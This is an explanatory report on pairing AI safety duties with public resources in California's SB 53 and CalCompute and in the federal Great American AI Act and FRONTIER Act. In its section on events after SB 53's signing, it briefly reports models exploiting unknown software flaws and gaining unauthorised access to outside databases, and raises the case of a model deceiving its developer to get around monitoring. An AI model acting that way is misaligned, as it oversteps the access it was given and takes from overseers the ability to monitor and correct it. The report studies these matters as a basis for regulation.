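# Pairing AI safety obligations with public subsidies

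## What is traded when safety rules and public money share one package?

Some AI laws and programmes place safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI systems and also hand out public resources, such as computing power, research money or government contracts. California combined the two in a single law in 2025, members of Congress drafted a much larger federal package in 2026, and the European Union attaches conditions to the free supercomputer time it offers. The duties and the money often go to different people, and much of the argument over these packages is about who gets which.

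### Who has to follow the rules

The duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators need a test that a company can apply to itself, ideally before it starts work, and they have mostly settled on the number of calculations used to adjust a model's numerical parameters, or weights, during training. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run it knew of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

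The heavier duties also depend on money. The California Legislature reserved them for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members introduced in July, has two tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover a company that has spent billions of dollars from investors but still earns relatively little, which California's revenue test would miss. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the Californian law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta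 and Microsoft.

Thresholds like these become outdated quickly. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods allowed smaller training runs to produce dangerous models.

### What the duties require

A large developer's basic duty is to publish a safety plan explaining how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, what results would worry it, how it guards the weights against theft and how it decides on release. The plan covers catastrophic risk, which the California law and the federal bill define in nearly the same words: a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a danger such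 as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the California bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, so the developer sets its own. A company can still break the law by departing from its plan, which gives it some reason to promise little.

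Developers must also report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, the federal FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, and both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was physically harmed, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but not under California law.

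Outside audits are the most contested duty. An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan or judge whether the plan was any good, which is much harder. The FRONTIER Act would require both. Large developers would pay for a yearly compliance check. Very large ones would also hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed outside body, to judge at least every six months whether their precautions are adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the assessor a lot of discretion. California's legislators dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030 to soften opposition. The federal duties are still proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

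### Why compute is worth offering

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) attributes its high price to heavy demand and a specialised supply chain, in which firms such as Nvidia design the chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes them, and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon house them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of a single chip at tens of thousands of dollars, and Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

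Little of that spending goes to the training runs that legislators count. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI data showing that the most expensive single run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

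Whether compute is scarce or merely expensive changes from month to month. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), two analysts estimated that the world's capacity to produce AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. By late in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Prices were mixed in the last week of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the rent for one Nvidia B200 chip rose that week to $9.52 an hour, while the rent for a more expensive model fell. Epoch AI estimates that the top five AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so a government with money can find chips to rent.

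A university usually cannot afford large numbers of AI chips. At the November price, running 64 of those chips for 30 days cost about $440,000, a large bill for one research group but a trivial one for Anthropic. Nagar and Eaves make an economic case for public help, based on scientific knowledge being a public good. Nobody can be prevented from using it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Its producers therefore earn little from it and need outside funding, and their work increasingly requires AI chips.

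Governments respond with public compute, which is computing power that they own, rent or pay for and provide to chosen users for free or at a low price. The best-known American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines government supercomputers with donations from companies. Nagar and Eaves calculate that it amounts to roughly 5,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 200 to 500 times as much.

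### The other things on offer

Research money comes as grants, fellowships and prizes. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal discussion draft, would set up prize competitions on subjects ranging from chip design to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Government purchasing works differently from subsidies because the state is a customer. An agency can write safety terms into a contract and refuse to buy from a company that rejects them. Contracts can also loosen safety duties. For example, California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

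Governments sometimes instead offer land for data centres, faster permits or relief from state law. That relief comes through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would preempt only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

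For the largest developers, these substitutes probably matter more than compute does. If a government rented 5,000 B200 chips for a full year, a more powerful fleet than NAIRR's, and gave all the time to Anthropic, the gift would be worth about $417 million at the November price. That equals four days of the company's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the biggest developers are now planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Public compute on its present scale is therefore a substantial benefit to a university or a start-up but a negligible one to the companies that the safety rules are written for.

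### Four ways to join duties and money

A bundled bill places duties on some parties and gives money or services to others, with no legal link between the two. For example, SB 53 imposes safety duties on developers and also orders a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Whether developers meet those duties has no effect on the cluster.

A conditional benefit is a grant, contract, lease or compute allocation that a recipient gets only by meeting stated requirements. Companies may use EuroHPC, a network of supercomputers that European countries share, if they commit to publishing their results. That condition concerns openness, but a funder could attach a safety requirement in the same way.

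An earmark reserves public money for one use, which here is safety research or independent testing. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

A funder can also use public money to discourage regulation, by threatening to withhold it from a state that adopts AI rules the funder opposes. Brookings describes a "punitive executive order" that the federal government has used to try to deter states from making their own AI policy.

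| Structure | Who pays | Who receives | Who is bound | What non-compliance costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled bill | State or federal budget | Universities, researchers, start-ups | Frontier developers | A fine; the subsidy carries on |
| Conditional benefit | The body that funds the resource | The applicant | The same applicant | The grant, contract or computing time |
| Earmark | Public budget, sometimes with industry fees | Testing bodies, safety researchers | The agency that spends the money | The agency's right to the money; developers lose nothing |
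| Condition against regulation | Federal government | States | The same states | Federal money |

A bundled bill and a conditional benefit give a developer different financial reasons to comply. Under a bundled bill, a company considering only its finances obeys the rules when doing so costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The subsidy does not affect this decision, because it goes to someone else and continues whatever the company does. Under a conditional benefit, the value of the benefit replaces the fine in the calculation. The company can also turn down the benefit and the duties with it, which no statute would allow, so a conditional benefit binds only companies that want what the government is offering.

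Fines alone are a weak incentive for companies that spend this much. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. A company may care more about its reputation and the prospect of harsher laws than about the fine, but neither comes from the subsidy.

The subsidy in a bundled bill can win votes by giving universities, unions and researchers a reason to support a bill whose duties will never apply to them. CalCompute's planning body has 14 seats for academics and national laboratories, organised labour, public-interest groups and technical experts, and the law reserves none for frontier developers. When industry groups objected to SB 53, legislators responded by trimming the duties, for instance by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as the California Assembly Committee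 on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded.

Legislators who vote for a package because of its subsidy also risk ending up with only the safety duties, because the money usually needs a second decision. The California Legislature made the CalCompute section operative only once a budget act or another measure funds it, but put no such condition on the safety duties. In Congress, likewise, authorising $100 million a year only permits the spending, and a separate appropriation has to provide the money.

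Real packages mix these structures, and legislators can later separate the parts. The Great American AI Act put safety duties, NAIRR, the CAISI earmark and preemption into one draft. In July 2026 its sponsors introduced the safety duties separately as the FRONTIER Act. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), promises developers a single national standard and mentions no compute or research money. In that version, developers both bear the duties and receive the benefit, which is relief from state rules.

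### What people dispute

Supporters argue that public money wins over groups that would otherwise ignore a safety bill, so rules pass that would have failed alone. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which companies that bargain with the state over money and access come to steer the rules meant to govern them. Another concern is capability diffusion, since cheap compute may give more people the means to build or misuse powerful AI. Researchers disagree about whether public resources draw effort towards safety or mostly speed up work on making AI more capable.

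## What did California get by joining a safety law to a public computing cluster?

California's legislators have twice put safety duties for AI developers and a public computing cluster in the same bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Developers have had to follow the law's safety rules since January 2026. The cluster, CalCompute, still had no state money in December 2026, and an independent group was writing the plan for it.

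### The first bill and its veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047, to cover models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, developers would have needed defences against theft, a written safety protocol and a way to shut down the model and every copy they controlled. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

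The strictest rule banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could therefore have disclosed everything it knew about a model and still broken the law by selling access to it.

CalCompute, the public computing cluster, was already in this bill. In the opening findings, legislators gave the state the job of avoiding the most severe risks and ensuring that academics and start-ups could get compute. The bill would have required a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2026, but only if a budget act paid for it.

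In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also complained that the bill set strict standards by model size without properly considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both objections were to the bill's safety duties. CalCompute was in both the vetoed bill and the one that passed, so its presence alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

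### How SB 53 started with the cluster

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, explains the reasoning. Regulating too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. The state should therefore let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. Better evidence could later support stricter rules.

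Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out, and the February version dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener added the developers' duties in July. The vote is therefore good evidence that senators supported a public cluster and whistleblower protections, but weak evidence that they wanted to regulate AI companies.

Three advocacy groups with different priorities sponsored the bill. Encode Justice, a youth-led group, and the Secure AI Project, which works on policy for severe AI risks, mainly wanted to make developers disclose their safety practices and to protect employees who reported dangers. For Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, the public cluster was a central part of the bill's appeal. By September the supporters also included labour groups and one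 frontier developer, Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

### What the amendments removed

Lawmakers strengthened the bill in July, then weakened it in September. The July committee followed the working group's advice on outside assessment and added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models. Neither requirement was in the bill sent to the governor.

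| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 with the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply above | 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 calculations and $100 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk was unreasonable | Legal if the developer published its reasoning | Legal if the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
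| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| CalCompute plan due | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators made other, less noticeable changes in September. The July draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the signed law, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature change it. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk. The draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally,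 but under the signed law they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

One change instead broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk. In the July version, a risk qualified if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the signed law lowered that number to 50. This probably matters little in practice, because the scenarios that worry legislators, such as an engineered disease, would exceed either threshold.

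### The duties that survived

A large developer must review its published safety plan every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires the developer to summarise, with each new frontier model, its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

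Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although a late amendment excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The confidential summaries cover a period the public rarely sees, when a company is using a powerful model internally but has not yet released it. Developers must submit them every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders have to rely on the Office of Emergency Services to notice a problem.

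The whistleblower rules may turn out to be the strongest part of the law. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give those employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, whereas only the Attorney General can sue over the transparency and reporting duties. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless.

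### A plan for a cluster

SB 53 creates a consortium to write a framework for a public computing cluster, but it does not create the cluster itself. The consortium sits inside the Government Operations Agency, which manages much of the state's administration, and dissolves once the framework reaches the Legislature. Even the planning depends on an appropriation, so nobody had to write the framework until it was funded.

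The framework must include a survey of the state's existing computing facilities, a cost estimate for CalCompute, possible funding sources and a proposed process for choosing users and projects. Legislators set no size, budget or opening date, but they required "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it, housed at the University of California if possible. That appears to rule out a simpler programme that only gave researchers credit to spend with commercial cloud companies. The university could accept private donations for the cluster, so the companies bound by the safety rules could help pay for it.

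Safety is one of the cluster's stated aims, along with ethics, equity and sustainability. The Assembly committee described CalCompute as a resource for AI research and safety testing, but the law reserves no computing time for testing. A researcher could therefore use the cluster for work unrelated to safety. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists the law's benefits, with CalCompute under "Innovation" and incident reporting under "Safety".

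### What happened after the signing

The duties took effect on schedule, but there is little official evidence yet about how well they work. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report on incidents each year, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblowers.

GovAI reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 probably did not require developers to report such events. The signed law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July draft also covered damage to money or property, but legislators dropped this as a concession to the bill's opponents. A developer might still have to report a model that deceived it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. In September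 2026, less than a year after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to examine a wider definition that would cover the recent incidents.

CalCompute did worse. The state left it out of the budget during a review in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent organisation already working with the Government Operations Agency then decided to form the consortium itself. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The members include researchers from seven Californian universities, and Empire AI, a New York computing initiative, is also taking part.

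This kept the project alive, but a self-formed group is not the body that legislators designed. The law called for three labour members chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly and three public-interest members chosen by a Senate committee. A self-formed group doesn't have to include either. Its report, due by 1 January 2027, may also carry less weight, because the state's duty to produce one depended on an appropriation that was never made. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's tracker of official reports, lists the framework with that deadline and shows no filing.

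Romo's group is mapping which universities, agencies and communities have computing capacity, which lack it and how they could share it, and hopes to keep the map up to date. Its larger aim is political. On its website, California Compute, the consortium argues that CalCompute should end the dominance of three cloud companies and a few rich laboratories in frontier AI. The map is useful for that purpose but does not provide any computing capacity. In June Newsom announced a contract that gave state agencies half-price access to Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of those laboratories.

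### Certifying the people who check

Newsom signed a separate bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. It sets up a way to certify independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, will bar anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

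SB 813 created a supply of verifiers but did not require frontier developers to hire them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Illinois had gone further in July by requiring yearly outside audits of major developers. Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued an order asking the Government Operations Agency whether California should make verification compulsory and place verifiers inside the laboratories. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models and gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verifiers. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

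Certification does not determine who pays for the checking. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes how METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to price their services, and OpenAI provided the credits. If outside investigators need that much AI to do their work, their independence depends partly on who supplies it.

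### A new purpose for CalCompute

The agency responded on 16 November 2026 with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield, an expert on legal and regulatory design, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards itself rather than leave them to the companies, as SB 53 does. Independent testing would be required during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

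The agency also recommended a narrower role for CalCompute, as a publicly owned and operated cluster where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks, StateScoop reported. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to verification organisations would fund the cluster.

The proposal would link the safety duties to the cluster for the first time by making developers pay for a cluster that helps outsiders check on them. It would also free the project from the yearly budget fights that stopped it in 2026. Romo supports the recommendation but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of what communities need. Once the cluster existed, this disagreement would affect how it was used, because a chip testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities cannot run a community project at the same time.

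The surcharge might not raise much. Renting 64 Nvidia B200 chips for a year would cost about $5.3 million at late November 2026 prices. To cover that with a 10 per cent surcharge, developers would have to pay verifiers $53 million a year. Split among eight companies, the upper end of Brookings' estimate of how many SB 53 covers, that is almost $7 million each. They can afford it, but the surcharge would fund only a cluster suited to a few research groups. It would also make verification slightly more expensive, giving developers a reason to buy less if they could choose how much. A fixed schedule of compulsory checks would remove much of that incentive.

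Chips alone would not give researchers access to closed models either. Researchers could study open-weight models on CalCompute, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and run their models on computers they control. Outsiders who test those models buy tokens or receive free credits, as METR did. CalCompute could replace the credits only if developers placed their weights on the public cluster, which would create another target for thieves. Otherwise, CalCompute would mainly support frontier testing indirectly, by letting researchers develop methods on open models and analyse results.

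A proposed ballot initiative would have drawn on a much larger source of money, but to run a safety commission rather than to provide public compute. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed the plan in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (January 2026). The initiative would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission with the power to delay some expansions of AI capability, issue emergency orders and fine companies up to 20 per cent of their Californian revenue. Registration fees, penalties and yearly charges of up to 0.5 per cent of that revenue would have gone into a California AI Safety Fund to pay for the commission, which the Office expected to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. For every $1 billion a company earned in the state, it could have owed $5 million a year in these charges, nearly enough to rent those 64 chips.

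The initiative does not appear to have become law. In November the Government Operations Agency was still recommending emergency powers and compulsory oversight, which the initiative would already have created. The agency's proposals also need legislation. Legislators would have to require developers to hire verifiers before there were reliable fees to surcharge. Newsom, who commissioned the plan, leaves office in January 2027.

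## What has Washington offered in return for safety rules?

Members of Congress have drafted a bargain like California's on a much larger scale. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with research resources, money for a federal testing body and relief from state laws. On 23 July they introduced the duties as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the relief from state laws and dropped the research resources. Both texts were still proposals in early December. By then the White House had turned to voluntary commitments from the companies.

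### What the June draft contained

The safety duties in the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* closely followed California's, with the same revenue threshold and reporting deadline. The main addition was to let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of published safety plans, which California leaves to developers.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, a little over three days of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so state fines might still be higher.

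Large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to check their compliance and judge their precautions twice a year. CAISI would issue the licences, and it would have to revoke one if models that the organisation had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In return, nobody could sue the verifiers over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to be the main check on verifiers, as lawsuits are for other professions.

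Besides its $100 million a year, CAISI would gain a statutory basis. It could charge verifiers and large developers fees, up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without an appropriation from Congress. The fees would partly protect it from the kind of budget decision that left CalCompute unfunded.

The draft was less generous to researchers. It would have written NAIRR into law, making it harder for a future administration to close, and given the National Science Foundation a year to establish it with an office of at least three full-time staff. Universities, non-profits and government agencies could have used it, as could companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. But the draft provided no chips and authorised no public money. It only allowed NAIRR to accept donations from private companies.

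A "significant percentage" of NAIRR's computing time would go to projects on AI safety and security or on other topics in the public interest. The wording is loose enough that medical research alone could meet the target. The programme's managers would also have to set safety requirements for users and audit the users' research, so NAIRR was one of the few benefits in the draft that came with a safety condition.

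Many other groups stood to gain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools, grants for universities outside the top 100 recipients of federal research money, and security grants for people who maintain widely used open-source software. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Companies would get a ten-year extension of the law that lets them share information about cyberattacks without fear of antitrust action.

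Frontier developers' main benefit was the three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The duties, the audits and CAISI's legal basis would expire with it unless Congress renewed them. Preemption would begin on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire verifiers, so the main federal rules would apply to them for about two of the three years.

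The draft also bundled relief with federal duties without making the relief conditional on compliance, even for developers that had both. A developer that ignored its duties would risk fines, but states still could not enforce their own development rules against it. Congress could have limited preemption to developers with a satisfactory assessment, which would have given them another reason to comply.

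### What each sponsor gave up

Obernolte had supported the failed attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state laws. He accepted binding federal duties and outside assessments to get one. Trahan, the Democrat who joined him, had favoured stronger oversight but accepted broad preemption of state laws. She wrote that she did so because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis by Charlie Bullock (2026) from the Institute for Law & AI, gives this account and describes the draft as a compromise that "everyone hates".

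Reactions to the draft were poor. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of placing strict requirements on companies. Neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

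The money for colleges and researchers did not prevent this opposition. The Democratic commission objected that the package was not strong enough for the problem, saying the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". More funding for NAIRR might have pleased universities, but it would not have satisfied people who thought the safety rules were too weak or the loss of state laws too great.

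### Why a supporter of the federal rules opposed the draft

Bullock concludes that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

The argument in favour is mostly about what states cannot do. AI may create severe national-security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation would then fall to the federal government, which has far more money and expertise than any state. Agencies take a long time to build the necessary expertise, so Congress should start now, even with modest rules.

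Illinois's new audit law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards, but the field has hardly any, and the companies being audited pay the auditors' fees. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to deal with. A federal body that licensed auditors could set rules on conflicts of interest and exclude those that approved everything.

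Published safety plans have a similar weakness. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better plan, but the Commerce Department could demand one under the draft.

The unfavourable half is preemption, whose reach depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating". The draft defined development broadly, to include training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe to release. Bullock expects judges to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it struck down a Californian restriction on meat sales because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already covered. By the same logic, a state law on chatbots and children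 might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. A Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not yet written. State legislatures have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and they will probably want stronger ones as the risks become more obvious. The draft would have stopped them from passing those from 2027 to 2029, perhaps leaving the country with rules designed for the models of 2026.

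This objection is persuasive because the losses would be automatic, while the gains would depend on the Commerce Department. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. If Lutnick's department wrote weak rules, states would have given up their own laws for very little. The three-year limit reduces the damage, but the federal duties would expire on the same day.

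How much states would lose is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the preemption clause to have the greatest effect on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but was unsure about laws that cover both development and use. Some commentators thought the clause would affect only those three states' frontier safety laws. Bullock doubts this, but says most of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it were amended to preempt state laws only on subjects the federal rules cover.

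Two other gaps weakened the framework. It would protect employees only for reporting violations of federal law, although a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. A developer that hired a verifier and handed over its records might also be free to ignore the verifier's advice.

### The case for a single standard

The sponsors argued that safety and national competitiveness both needed federal rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte called for a clear framework that promotes innovation and protects Americans from emerging risks. When the bill came out in July, Representative Scott Franklin stressed that start-ups would not face rules meant for a handful of companies, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

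A single standard would save developers some administrative work. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours to report a critical incident, far less than California does, and maximum fines also differ among the states. But their transparency rules are otherwise almost identical, so following all of them probably costs little more than following the strictest. Protection from future state laws is worth much more to developers, because the oversight that California's government recommended in November could cost them far more than publishing a safety plan.

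Even so, some in industry opposed the draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* cited their resistance as one reason many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the House.

Developers soon had another reason to want a statute. On 12 June the Trump administration used its powers over exports to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock criticises the government for relying on powers that were not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. Federal legislation could limit officials' power over developers as well as restrict developers themselves, and the sponsors used that possibility in July.

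### What survived in the July bill

The FRONTIER Act has nine sections, compared with the draft's 45. Its sponsors kept the frontier safety rules, with considerable changes, and dropped almost everything else.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether precautions are adequate | All developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only the "very large" developers; a compliance audit for "large" ones |
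| Body in charge | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| CAISI funding | $100 million a year authorised | None |
| NAIRR | Established by law, without public money | Left out |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting breaches of federal law | Left out |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on frontier transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting |

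The emergency power is the most important addition. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals only after a new finding of danger. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Verifiers would have to refer imminent dangers to the Secretary within 72 hours. This only partly closes the gap Bullock found in enforcement, because a verifier who found inadequate precautions but no imminent danger would have less leverage over the company.

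Developers would get procedural rights in exchange. The Secretary would have to give reasons for an order, and the company could ask for a quick hearing at which the government had to justify it. This process would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export controls for that purpose again. But under the U.S. House text, courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and officials could act without warning if they judged the danger too urgent.

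Preemption survived in a form close to the compromise Bullock had proposed. States could not impose new obligations on developers in the three areas that the federal rules cover. They would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors and control over their own purchasing. The sponsors' summary names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The June summary gave an expiry date for the preemption, but this one does not, so states might lose fewer powers but for longer.

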